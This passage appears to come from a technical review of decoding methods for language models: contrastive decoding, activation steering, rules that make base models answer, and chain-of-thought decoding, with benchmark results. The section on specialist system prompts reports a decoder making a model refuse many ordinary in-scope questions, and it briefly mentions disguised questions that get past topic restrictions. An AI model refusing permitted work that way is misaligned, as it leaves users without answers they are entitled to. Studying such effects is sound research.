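Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, tested more varied instructions. They used IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that code can check, and moved the constraints into the system prompt. Their comparison prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Strict accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows:

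| Model | g = 1 (no contrast) | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

The average gain at g = 2 was 3.1 percentage points, and Llama accounted for more than half of the total gain. At g = 3, every model except Llama did worse than with no contrast.

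The gain also depends on how well the prompt is written. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B the same constraints in five wordings. Without contrast, accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8%. At g = 2 it ranged from 65.0% to 68.6%, and the wording that was most accurate without contrast gained the least. A contrastive decoder can therefore compensate for a poorly worded prompt, which is useful to anyone who cannot test many wordings.

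Better compliance may lower the answer's quality. Komorowski and colleagues compared their own method with others, including contrastive decoding with g = 2 and a comparison prompt that left out the instruction. A judge model scored the quality of the answers that met every constraint.

| Model | Answers meeting every constraint, greedy → contrastive | Quality score, greedy → contrastive | Product of the two, greedy → contrastive |
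|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 → 73.9 | 81.3 → 72.6 | 53.7 → 53.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.2 → 67.3 | 74.1 → 67.4 | 46.8 → 45.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.7 → 81.0 | 82.3 → 73.2 | 69.7 → 59.3 |

Contrastive decoding helped none of the three models on the combined measure. It reduced both compliance and quality for Gemma, which already followed most of the instructions. The results were better in five-turn conversations with complex system prompts, where the share of replies that satisfied the system prompt rose from 48.4% to 58.8% for Llama, from 47.9% to 49.2% for Qwen and from 52.4% to 57.9% for Gemma. Contrastive decoding can only amplify an effect that already exists, so the system prompts must still have been affecting the probabilities several turns later.

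Some decoders add a reward to the contrast. *SyRuP* (2026) reports that this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score for following system prompts from 3.25 to 3.95, while methods that changed only the prompt brought modest improvements. The reward is a separate signal of which tokens follow the system prompt, so this result is weaker evidence about the model's own probabilities than a result from contrast alone would be.

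### When the habit is being helpful

Training an assistant creates broader habits than memorised proverbs. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on instructions that go against these habits, and reports that no earlier benchmark did so. Dong and colleagues' most striking results come from this kind of instruction. They told models to play a student who is bad at mathematics, and Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of school problems. This fell to 31.5% with g = 2 and to 11% with g = 3.

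The weak student's low scores alone do not prove that the model was following the instruction, because a broken model would also fail at mathematics. But Dong and colleagues also told the model to play a strong student. At g = 2, the strong student's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90%, so most of the weak student's decline must come from following the instruction. At g = 3, the strong student's accuracy fell to 75.5%, so some of the weak student's further decline is probably due to the model getting worse at mathematics.

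They also told models to act as specialists, such as a medical assistant, and to refuse questions on other subjects. Llama-3.1-8B refused 18% of ordinary off-topic questions without contrast and 61% with g = 2. But it also accepted fewer questions within its speciality, 73% with g = 2 compared with 99% without contrast. Contrasting with the generic assistant amplified everything the system prompt changed, including a general reluctance to answer.

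A more specific comparison prompt, describing an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role, largely solved this problem. With g = 4, Llama refused 63% of ordinary off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of those within its speciality. The specific prompt did little against off-topic questions disguised to get past the restriction, raising refusals only from 1.4% to 4.8%, whereas the generic prompt had raised them to 15% at g = 2. Whoever writes the comparison prompt therefore has considerable influence over which behaviour the decoder strengthens.

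### What it costs

A second prompt roughly doubles the computation for each token, so Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided models twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, and each did better on two of the other four. Guidance needs less memory than the larger model. Lee and colleagues' method uses two comparison prompts, one with a different directive and one with a different passage, and takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling.

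A high g also lowers accuracy on tasks that need more than following the instruction. On 164 short Python problems, Sanchez and colleagues found that CodeGen-350M, a small code-writing model, solved 11.0% on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at g = 1.1 and 8.6% at g = 2. When two much larger models, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, worked through arithmetic problems step by step, stronger guidance produced more answers in a valid format, but past a certain point fewer were correct.

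Even weak guidance can hide an ability. Without guidance, CodeGen-350M solved 22.0% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts. At g = 1.1 this fell to 20.1%, although first attempts improved. The model no longer solved some problems that it had occasionally solved before.

Contrastive decoding can also make a correct answer wrong. A fact that the model knows has a high probability with or without the passage, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, while some other phrase from the passage may have a very high ratio. Lee and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, and gave it a passage containing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". The model correctly answered "Rashida Jones" with ordinary sampling, but "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding.

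Across their six models, context-aware decoding raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1 on passages that contradicted memorised facts, but lowered it from 74.7 to 72.6 on ordinary passages. Using separate strengths for the directive and the passage avoided this trade-off, scoring 67.4 on the contradictory passages and 75.5 on the ordinary ones. They set the directive's strength at twice the passage's because the directive mainly affected results on the contradictory passages.

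Prompting also achieved part of this. On one of the conflict tests, a stricter instruction to follow the passage even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge raised the score from 56.9 to 60.3, and contrastive decoding then raised it to 66.8. Most of the gain came from the decoder, unlike in the Alpaca experiment.

### Changing the activations instead

A method that alters the model's internal computation produced much larger gains on MemoTrap. In *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025) worked with FLAN-T5, an older model family in which one part of the network reads the prompt and another writes the answer. They first tried DoLa, the decoder that contrasts layers. On IFEval, it raised the smallest model's accuracy from 20.4% to 22.9% but lowered the largest model's from 28.8% to 25.3%.

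The intermediate layers of FLAN-T5 have not learned to predict the next token, and the predictions read from them change erratically from layer to layer. In one case, DoLa moved a required keyword from fifth place to first. In another, the prompt asked for a blog post ending with a specified sentence. Ordinary decoding produced only that sentence, which passed the automatic check. DoLa produced something closer to a blog post but left the sentence out.

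Sun and colleagues then tried activation steering. For each of 100 MemoTrap examples, they calculated a change to one layer's activations that would make the requested word more likely relative to the memorised one. They added the average of these changes to the activations while the model answered 300 other examples. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 99.7% for FLAN-T5-Large and from 60.3% to 92.3% for the smallest model.

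Each example required a different word, so the averaged change should carry little information about any one word. The model must have taken the right word from each prompt, so it could already read and copy the word, and it failed because it favoured the habit. This is better evidence of an existing ability than a modest gain from contrastive decoding, but the researchers also contributed more. They supplied 100 examples from the same narrow task, labelled with the right and wrong endings, and the published figures are for the best layer and strength they found.

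Sun and colleagues tested DoLa on IFEval and steering on MemoTrap, but did not test contrasting prompts with and without the instruction, so their experiments do not show how steering compares with that method. The closest results come from Shi and colleagues, who found that contrasting prompts in this way raised MemoTrap accuracy by 3.0 and 6.7 points in two larger FLAN-T5 models. The gap between these gains and those from steering is large enough that steering probably has a real advantage here.

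### When the conversation creates the habit

A habit can also form within a single conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". They then added 1 to 50 exchanges in which they had written the assistant's reply as "EU", and asked a new question. Across five instructions with fixed answers and all conversation lengths, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction an average of 99% of the time, and Qwen3 235B 1%. Scores on two standard benchmarks, one of scientific knowledge and one of instruction following, did not significantly predict how often a model followed the instruction.

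Results ranged from 4% to 70% for instructions that required full replies, such as translating into Russian after a series of translations into French. Follow-up tests on three models suggest that a pattern of varied replies is easier to resist than one repeated word, even when the replies are unrelated to the questions.

Habits from training could strengthen or weaken the pattern's effect. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the fixed-answer instructions that agreed with its training, such as instructions to say "I love being helpful" or that the earth is round, but only 6% of those that told it to say the opposite. Some departures from the instruction are not clearly failures, though, because the user kept asking questions without objecting to the wrong replies, and a person might take that as a sign that the instruction no longer mattered.

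Camassa and Shiller also tested two of the models with reasoning enabled, which made the models write out their reasoning before answering. On the fixed-answer instructions, GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4 70B from 2% to 68%. On the instructions that called for full replies, GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%. Unlike a contrastive decoder, which reweights the next token, reasoning adds text that the answer's probabilities then also depend on.

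Hermes-4 sometimes reasoned correctly that it should follow the instruction, then gave the answer from the pattern anyway. The main experiment always used a temperature of 0, so it shows which answer was most probable but not how probable the instructed answer was. For the models with public weights, comparing the probability of "USA" with and without the instruction would show whether the instruction had an effect that a contrastive decoder could amplify.

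## Can a model never trained to follow instructions do so once its output probabilities are edited?

Most of the models in the contrastive tests had already had instruction tuning and were failing at particular requests. A base model, which has had no such tuning, may not answer a request at all. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", which is a plausible next line. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited a base model's next-token distributions with three hand-written rules to try to make it answer. This is the most direct test of whether such edits are enough, because the rules involve no training, no second neural network and no example answers in the prompt.

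### Three rules

The rules give every token a score at each step, and a softmax turns the scores into a distribution of their own, p_rules. The decoder multiplies this by the base model's distribution:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) ÷ Z(x).

Here w is a possible next token, x is the prompt and everything written so far, and Z(x) rescales the products so they add up to 1. A score of s multiplies a token's probability relative to an unscored token by e^s.

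Using greedy decoding, Hewitt and colleagues applied the rules to Llama-2-7B. Its opponent was the same model after instruction tuning on 1,030 examples, and a language model judged which of the two gave the better answer, with a correction for length. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The base model won 2.4% of the time without the rules and 24.4% with all three. Removing one rule at a time gave these results:

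| Rule | Score | Effect on a token's odds | Win rate without this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ending likelier as the answer grows | 15 × length ÷ 250, for the end-of-text token | × 20 after 50 tokens, × 400 after 100 | 10.4% |
| Penalise tokens already used | −1.5 | ÷ 4.5 | 14.3% |
| Shift 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts | −6 to +1 | between ÷ 400 and × 2.7 | 16.3% |

The ending rule counters base models' tendency to keep generating text for too long. Suppose the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.001 at the end of a sentence, and the best alternative has 0.5. Without the rule, greedy decoding continues because the alternative is 500 times as likely. If the rule is the only edit to the probabilities, the end-of-text token overtakes the alternative after about 104 tokens.

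The repetition penalty addresses another problem Hewitt noticed during development, where the model wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept producing variations on it. The fixed shifts lower the probability of words such as "I" and "should", which often began needless refusals, and of the symbols that mark conversation turns, which the model tended to copy. They also slightly raise the probability of line breaks, list markers and exclamation marks.

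The three losses in the table add up to 32 percentage points, but the rules together gain only 22, so they must depend on one another. For example, stopping in time barely improves an answer that consists of copied formatting.

The rules contain no information about recipes or any other subject. They use the instruction only to penalise repetition of its words, because the published code starts its list of used tokens at the user's message. When a user asked the edited model about the rules of kickball, the explanation therefore came from the base model. Of the three answers printed in the paper, only that one was really good. Hewitt concedes in a blog post about the experiment that the examples "aren't amazing", but calls the rules a "constructive proof" that simple operations can produce instruction following. Hewitt adds that training probably does not work by learning these particular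 rules.

### Was the right answer there all along?

If three crude rules are enough, the base model may already connect instructions with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by checking whether the model, given an instruction, assigned a higher probability to a good response to it than to a good response to a different instruction. The base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, an open model from early 2024, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

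A model can pass this test and still almost never answer. Suppose that after the tiramisu request it gives a tiramisu recipe a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, a biography of Darwin 10⁻⁹⁰ and a further request 10⁻⁶. It ranks the recipe far above the biography but will almost always write something else. On this account, pretraining teaches the model which responses fit which instructions, but the model still lacks a general tendency to write text that looks like a response. This tendency need not depend on the instruction, which would explain why such simple rules can supply part of it.

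The ranking test is fairly weak evidence by itself. A text about mascarpone is more likely after any mention of tiramisu, even one that isn't a request, so topic alone could account for much of the 80.4%. Length also affects the ranking, since a short wrong response can easily be more probable than a long right one.

A training experiment gives better support. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on responses alone, with the instructions left blank, and it won 43.3% of comparisons with the normally tuned model. This changed the weights rather than the decoding, but the training never showed the model which instruction each response answered. Some responses restate the instruction, which might have revealed the pairing. On OLMo-7B, however, rewriting those responses barely changed the win rate, from 43.7% to 43.3%.

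Training a model on one narrow kind of response often made it follow other instructions too. Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems and 23.7% after training only on school mathematics, about as many as with the three rules. It won only 2.1% after training on chess games, because it then answered almost everything with a chess game.

### How many tokens have to change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured how much a tuned model's token choices differ from its base model's. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The largest differences were mostly in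 stylistic and cautionary words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and were more common near the beginning of an answer.

These figures measure how often the base model agrees with the chat model when given the chat model's preceding text at every position, including any opening that the base model would not have written. If disagreements fell at random, the two models would choose the same first 20 tokens in only about 0.6% of answers. Disagreements cluster near the beginning, so the real share is probably lower. One early disagreement can lead the base model to write a list of further questions. The high agreement later in the answers therefore suggests that the base model can continue a good answer, but not that it would begin one.

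A small set of changes isn't necessarily a simple one. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time. Knowing which of the other 5% of moves to change, and to what, could still require most of the strong engine's skill. The three rules partly answer this objection, because they are a simple recipe that finds some of the changes that matter.

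Comparing only the top tokens also misses changes in the rest of the distribution. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction tuning changed Mistral-7B's token distributions throughout an answer, even with only three training examples. Putting example answers in the prompt changed the distributions substantially only for the first few tokens.

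### How far to trust the result

Zhao and colleagues also provide a nearly independent check that uses standard decoder settings, a temperature of 0 and a mild repetition penalty, instead of special rules. With these settings and no examples in the prompt, the base Mistral-7B scored 6.61 out of 10 for its first replies on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades. Three example answers in the prompt raised this to 7.00, and the official instruction-tuned version scored 8.06. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, while the tuned model's hardly did. Decoding thus brought a different base model much of the way to the tuned model's score, but again not all the way.

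Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules and their weights by hand on 56 separate instructions, so the rules also reflect what people had learned about how Llama-2-7B goes wrong. Some of those failures come from the prompt, whose turn markers meant little to a base model. One rule exists partly to stop the model from copying them. A more natural prompt might have raised the 2.4% without any rules.

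The judge may also have inflated the win rate, since model judges may like lists and a cheerful tone, and the rules encourage list markers and exclamation marks. This cannot explain the whole gain, because the win rate was still 16.3% without the rule that contains these adjustments. But a win rate does not measure the share of instructions that a model follows, and most of the requests were open ones, such as how the US states got their names. The result therefore concerns whether the model answers requests at all, and provides little evidence about whether it can meet exact constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.

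The most serious doubt is whether the base model had already learned from instructions. Nobody outside Meta can rule out that Llama 2's pretraining text included instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated their training experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include any, and reached similar conclusions. But they report the three-rule result only for Llama-2-7B, so the test most relevant to decoding lacks this control.

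Newer base models make this question harder to test because some may have learned to follow instructions during pretraining. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a prompt template. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time, which the researchers tentatively attribute to pretraining on questions joined to their answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the researchers call it a nearly pure base model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also attributes the Qwen2.5 models' ability to follow instructions to synthetic data in pretraining.

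*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that roughly the last 100 billion tokens of the base model's general training included about 6% instruction data and 8% written-out reasoning, partly to prepare it for later training. If a decoding change makes such a model follow instructions, the ability may come from the instruction data in its general training.

Liu and colleagues also show that a base model's failures can be misleading. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when it received only the question, but 0.0% when the question came in a conversation format designed for DeepSeek's R1-Zero model.

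### Does later training only bring out what pretraining taught?

The idea behind these experiments is the superficial alignment hypothesis from 2023. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, called this "at best, an over-simplification". They found that performance on specific tasks kept improving as a power law in the number of examples used in later training, whereas a few examples should be enough if that training taught only a format. They also found that later training could help models use new knowledge.

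Part of this dispute comes from the vagueness of the hypothesis, which Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to remove. They ask how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given weights θ.

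The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a short program scores highly on a task that would otherwise need a very long one, the model must already contain most of the information the task requires. Nobody can compute the shortest length, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to reach 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Following precise instructions took a longer program. On IFEval, the test of constraints that code can check, the best score for Olmo 3 7B with random weights was 26.6%, presumably because even nonsense can satisfy a rule such as "do not use commas". After pretraining, the best score was 68.5%, which took a program of about three megabytes. After the developers' instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, programs longer than about a kilobyte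 made little further difference.

Pretraining therefore made good performance reachable, and later training made it easy to reach. The second finding calls for some caution because the later training included data for both tests. Hidden instruction tuning is less likely to explain the first finding, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues mostly used pretrained models from before Olmo 3 received its instruction data.

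Their framework is also consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' power law, since each higher score may need more information. Very short programs, which in these experiments mostly contained prompts, brought only modest gains. The three rules fit this pattern because they take about 20 lines of code and get a base model part of the way to following instructions. But the measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. For the rules, that work included a person studying the model's mistakes.

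Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why training can resemble an edit to the probabilities. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The ideal result is then

q(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x),

where R is the reward for the whole answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. This is the same kind of product as Hewitt and colleagues', with rewards for whole texts in place of scores for tokens. An answer that starts out a million times less likely than another overtakes it only if its reward is higher by more than about 14β. Li and Liu place many forms of instruction following among the behaviours that a base model can already produce and that training makes reliable. Theirs is a conceptual argument, though, and it does not measure where any particular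 ability falls.

Studies of activations offer some evidence that the assistant's character also has roots in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted a direction associated with the assistant from two tuned models and added it to the activations of their base versions, which then tended to describe themselves like helpful people. Later training added other associations, such as being an AI. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for several character traits within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, and most of them could still steer the finished model.

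None of this supports the strongest version of the hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) asserts that no amount of later training can elicit an ability that pretraining did not supply. That is nearly true by definition if "elicit" means bringing out what is already there, but later training can also add things. Li and Liu point out that training on examples from a stronger model can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model learned the structure of an answer from a small amount of training on form alone, and its reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed. There is therefore much better evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to answer requests than that it supplies most of what a model needs to answer them well.

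## Can a right chain of reasoning lie behind a wrong first answer?

Questions with one right answer make it easier to test whether a base model can answer well. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) tested base models on arithmetic and simple factual questions. The models usually answered immediately and were often wrong. When the decoder started the answer with a less probable token, the same models often worked through the problem first and got it right.

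A chain of thought is text that works through a problem before answering it. Researchers usually got one by asking for it or by putting worked examples in the prompt. Wang and Zhou instead put only "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, so that a base model would try to answer.

### Ten openings instead of one

Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, has four steps:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens of the answer.
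2. Continue each of them with greedy decoding, which gives ten complete answers, or paths.
3. Find the tokens that state the final answer in each path. At each of these tokens, subtract the second-highest probability in the next-token distribution from the highest. The average of these gaps is the path's confidence.
4. Return the answer from the path with the highest confidence.

One of their questions was whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. PaLM-2 Large, a Google model from 2023, produced these paths among others:

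| Rank of first token | Path | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year. | 0.117 |
| 2 | Even | 0.207 |
| 3 | Odd | 0.198 |
| 4 | 1964, an even year. | 0.949 |
| 5 | He was born in an even year. | 0.0 |
| 8 | Cage was born in 1964, an even year. | 0.978 |

On the greedy path, the model must in a single step recall the year and work out whether it is even, and its top two tokens are almost equally likely. In the last path, the year is already in the text when the model chooses between "even" and "odd", so the choice is easy. The fifth path also gives the right answer, but its confidence of zero suggests a guess.

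On 100 questions of this kind, greedy decoding was right 57% of the time, little better than guessing, and chain-of-thought decoding was right 95% of the time. Larger PaLM-2 models did no better than smaller ones under greedy decoding, so testing with greedy decoding alone would not have shown their improvement.

The main test was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent for PaLM-2 Large and the smaller Mistral-7B:

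| Method | PaLM-2 Large | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, greedy decoding | 34.8 | 9.9 |
| Base model, majority vote over ten samples | 40.6 | 12.9 |
| Base model, chain-of-thought decoding | 63.2 | 25.1 |
| Base model, prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 75.1 | 17.5 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 67.8 | 31.2 |

The decoder closed 28 of the 33 points between the base PaLM-2 model and its instruction-tuned version, but it had to generate ten answers per question. Asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better and needed only one answer. Wang and Zhou preferred to avoid prompts because a prompt can teach a model how to solve a problem. That concern is reasonable for worked examples, but a bare request for steps contains no method for solving the problem, so both results suggest that the base model could already solve many of these problems. Mistral did better with the decoder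 than with the request, possibly because a small base model does not reliably follow instructions.

### Choosing among the paths

Finding a good path is of little use if the decoder cannot recognise it. Wang and Zhou compared several ways of choosing among ten paths on the first 100 GSM8K problems, which were somewhat easier for PaLM-2 than the full set:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% |
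| Path with the highest total probability | 37% |
| Path with the highest probability after adjusting for length | 51% |
| Path with the highest answer confidence | 72% |

Total probability favours short answers, which here are mostly guesses. In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer buys 16. Four of the five paths the researchers print end in $60, with confidences below 0.06. The other, the tenth path, reaches the right answer, $64, step by step, with a confidence of 0.994.

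Majority voting, also called self-consistency, would fail on those five paths. It samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer, which works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. A right answer that the model gives only 30% of the time will still win if the errors are scattered over many values, but if the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes that answer more certain to win. Voting was very effective when the samples contained reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised the GSM8K score of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Without a prompt that asks for reasoning, most of the sampled answers are guesses.

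Answer confidence works largely because it separates reasoned answers from guesses. Wang and Zhou read the most confident path for each of the 100 problems, and 88% of those paths contained a chain of thought. Confidence is less useful when every path contains reasoning. With a prompt that asked for steps, PaLM-2's most confident path was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a majority vote. Weighting each path's vote by its confidence gave 87.0%. With Mistral, the most confident path (40.2%) and the majority vote (39.4%) were about equally accurate, and the weighted vote reached 48.4%.

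The method uses no verifier that knows the right answer, but it does rely on some rules written by people. The researchers discarded responses that were empty, unfinished or ended in a question mark. They also had to specify how to find the final answer in a response, for example by taking the last number.

### Why ordinary sampling misses these paths

Sampling can produce any of the ten paths, but it rarely picks an improbable opening. Suppose the openings that lead to reasoning have a combined probability of 2%. Ten samples would include at least one of them only 18% of the time, and the vote would then usually be between one reasoned answer and nine guesses. Chain-of-thought decoding tries each of the ten openings once, however improbable it is.

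Raising the temperature does not solve this. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) reports first-token probabilities for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even at a temperature of 2, the twentieth most probable first token had a probability of about 0.18%, so eight samples would include it about 1.4% of the time. A higher temperature also makes every later token more random, including the digits in a calculation.

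Randomness after the first token can lower accuracy considerably. The base Mistral-7B answered 7.5% of GSM8K problems correctly with a single sample at a temperature of 0.7, compared with 9.9% with greedy decoding. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when they extended the method in *GCoT-Decoding*. With Gemma-7B, varying the first token and then decoding greedily gave 21.8% accuracy, while sampling every token gave 8 to 9%. Both versions used ten paths and the same rule for choosing among them.

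Branching later in the answer often fails because the early tokens already limit what is likely to follow, as in the programming example with "matrix_". Wang and Zhou asked how many apples two people have in total if one has three and the other has two more than the first. Mistral's greedy answer was "5". Once the decoder has written "5", few continuations lead back to the right answer, 8.

The best place to branch depends on where the mistake occurs. In the question about Cage, branching partway through an answer could work, since the model could insert the year before choosing "even" or "odd". Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Flaming-hot Initiation with Regular Execution Sampling for Large Language Models*, tested several positions by using a very high temperature for a single token. They used Qwen2-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics and measured how often at least one of ten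 answers was right. Doing this at the first token raised that rate from 66.4% to 70.0%. Doing it at the first token of the second or third line, after a correct beginning, added about one point or less. Doing it where a separate scoring model detected the first error added 2.5 points, from 75.7% to 78.2%. A late branch can therefore help if it comes before the mistake, but the decoder needs a way to locate the mistake.

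### Where the reasoning was missing

Wang and Zhou also used artificial tasks to vary the difficulty. In one task, a coin starts heads up, several people each either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must answer whether it is still heads up. With two people, chain-of-thought decoding raised PaLM-2's accuracy from 70% to 94%. With three it rose only from 53% to 57%, and with four from 48% to 55%. Each score comes from 100 yes-or-no questions, so 57% and 55% are barely distinguishable from guessing.

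On arithmetic expressions, accuracy rose from 39% to 56% on the easiest set and from 0% to 16% on the hardest. The gains were nearly equal, but most answers on the hardest set were still wrong. When the researchers read the paths, they found correct chains for problems that took one or two steps, but few for longer ones. In coin-flip problems, the model lost track of which side was up. In arithmetic, it tended to calculate from left to right, which turned 6 + 8 × 3 + 5 into 47 instead of 35.

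On such tasks, the researchers concluded that worked examples in the prompt partly teach the model the procedure. The examples showed it how to write down the state after every step, and it mostly copied that pattern. This conclusion is plausible, but it comes from reading outputs, and no experiment tested whether the examples taught the model a procedure or reminded it of one it already knew. A search over ten paths can also miss rare chains. On the harder arithmetic problems, accuracy improved only when the decoder tried more openings, so some correct chains existed but ranked low.

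A model can also learn the conventions of a test from worked examples. One question asked whether it was plausible that Walker Buehler, a baseball player, "earned a trip to the penalty box", a feature of ice hockey. One of the model's decoding paths gave the answer "Sure, if he's playing hockey", which is sensible but was marked wrong. On this set of sports questions, chain-of-thought decoding scored 58.0% and greedy decoding 58.8%.

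### Replications and extensions

Luo and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment and found similar gains. Chain-of-thought decoding raised Mistral-7B from 10.5% to 21.9%, Gemma-7B from 11.6% to 25.4% and Llama 3.1 8B from 17.9% to 36.3%. Majority voting over ten samples reached 16.3%, 17.2% and 28.5% for the same three models, respectively.

They also found a weakness in how the method measures confidence. They added "So the answer is:" to the text and measured confidence on what the model wrote next, instead of on the last number in the text. This often removed most of the gain on two sets of mathematics problems. A likely reason is that a model can copy an earlier guess with high confidence. Wang and Zhou had used a similar phrase with PaLM-2, but only to locate the answer in the original path, where they measured confidence.

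The order of the search matters too. On 100 problems where the first path was wrong, Luo and colleagues found that the second path was right in 8, the third in 2, the fifth in 23 and the tenth in 44. Neighbouring openings often led to the same mistake, so their version skips some openings in the ranking, trying the first, second, third, fifth, eighth and so on. It also groups answers with similar meanings, so it can handle questions whose answers have no fixed wording. On a reading test, the share of Gemma-7B's responses that contained the right phrase rose from 42.8% with greedy decoding to 54.6% with their version. On GSM8K, their version beat the original method with Llama but not with Mistral or Gemma.

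### Once models reason by default

Chain-of-thought decoding is now mostly of historical interest as a way to get better answers, because developers train models to reason first. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that its original purpose mattered less once the prompt asked for reasoning. Varying the first token still made at least one success in many attempts more likely, but it often made a single attempt less likely to succeed. On short programming problems, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's success rate fell from 61.2% to 50.6% on one attempt but rose from 82.8% to 86.6% within ten attempts.

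The choice of opening may hardly affect a recent tuned model's accuracy. Kim and No had Gemma4-31B answer GSM8K problems from each of its twenty most probable first tokens. In the tuned version, the most probable token had a probability of 99.5% and the twentieth about three in ten million, yet accuracy was 96.7% from the first and 96.6% from the twentieth. In the base version, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 55.3%. The base model's most probable opening was therefore a good one on average, unlike the openings that led PaLM-2 to guess. Other tuned models were more sensitive to the opening than Gemma4-31B. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 90.1%.

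Later papers have used parts of the method for other purposes. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the paths and their confidence gaps to train models. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses a reasoning model's confidence to choose a token partway through its text, and branches there.

Confidence is a poor guide to correctness when every answer follows a long chain of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote. With Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the answer tokens predicted a right answer when reasoning was off, but a wrong one when it was on. The reasoning settles the answer before the model states it, so a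 high probability may show only how strongly the reasoning favors that answer. The study did not test using confidence to choose a single path, but its findings are consistent with PaLM-2's results when the prompt asked for steps.

Reasoning can both hurt and help majority voting. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models and found that it made their errors more alike. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model agreed rose from 38% to 51%. Voting cannot remove an error that most samples share. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average across both model sizes and all five benchmarks. On MATH-500 the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without reasoning.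 On the other four benchmarks, it captured about 16% with reasoning and 9% without.

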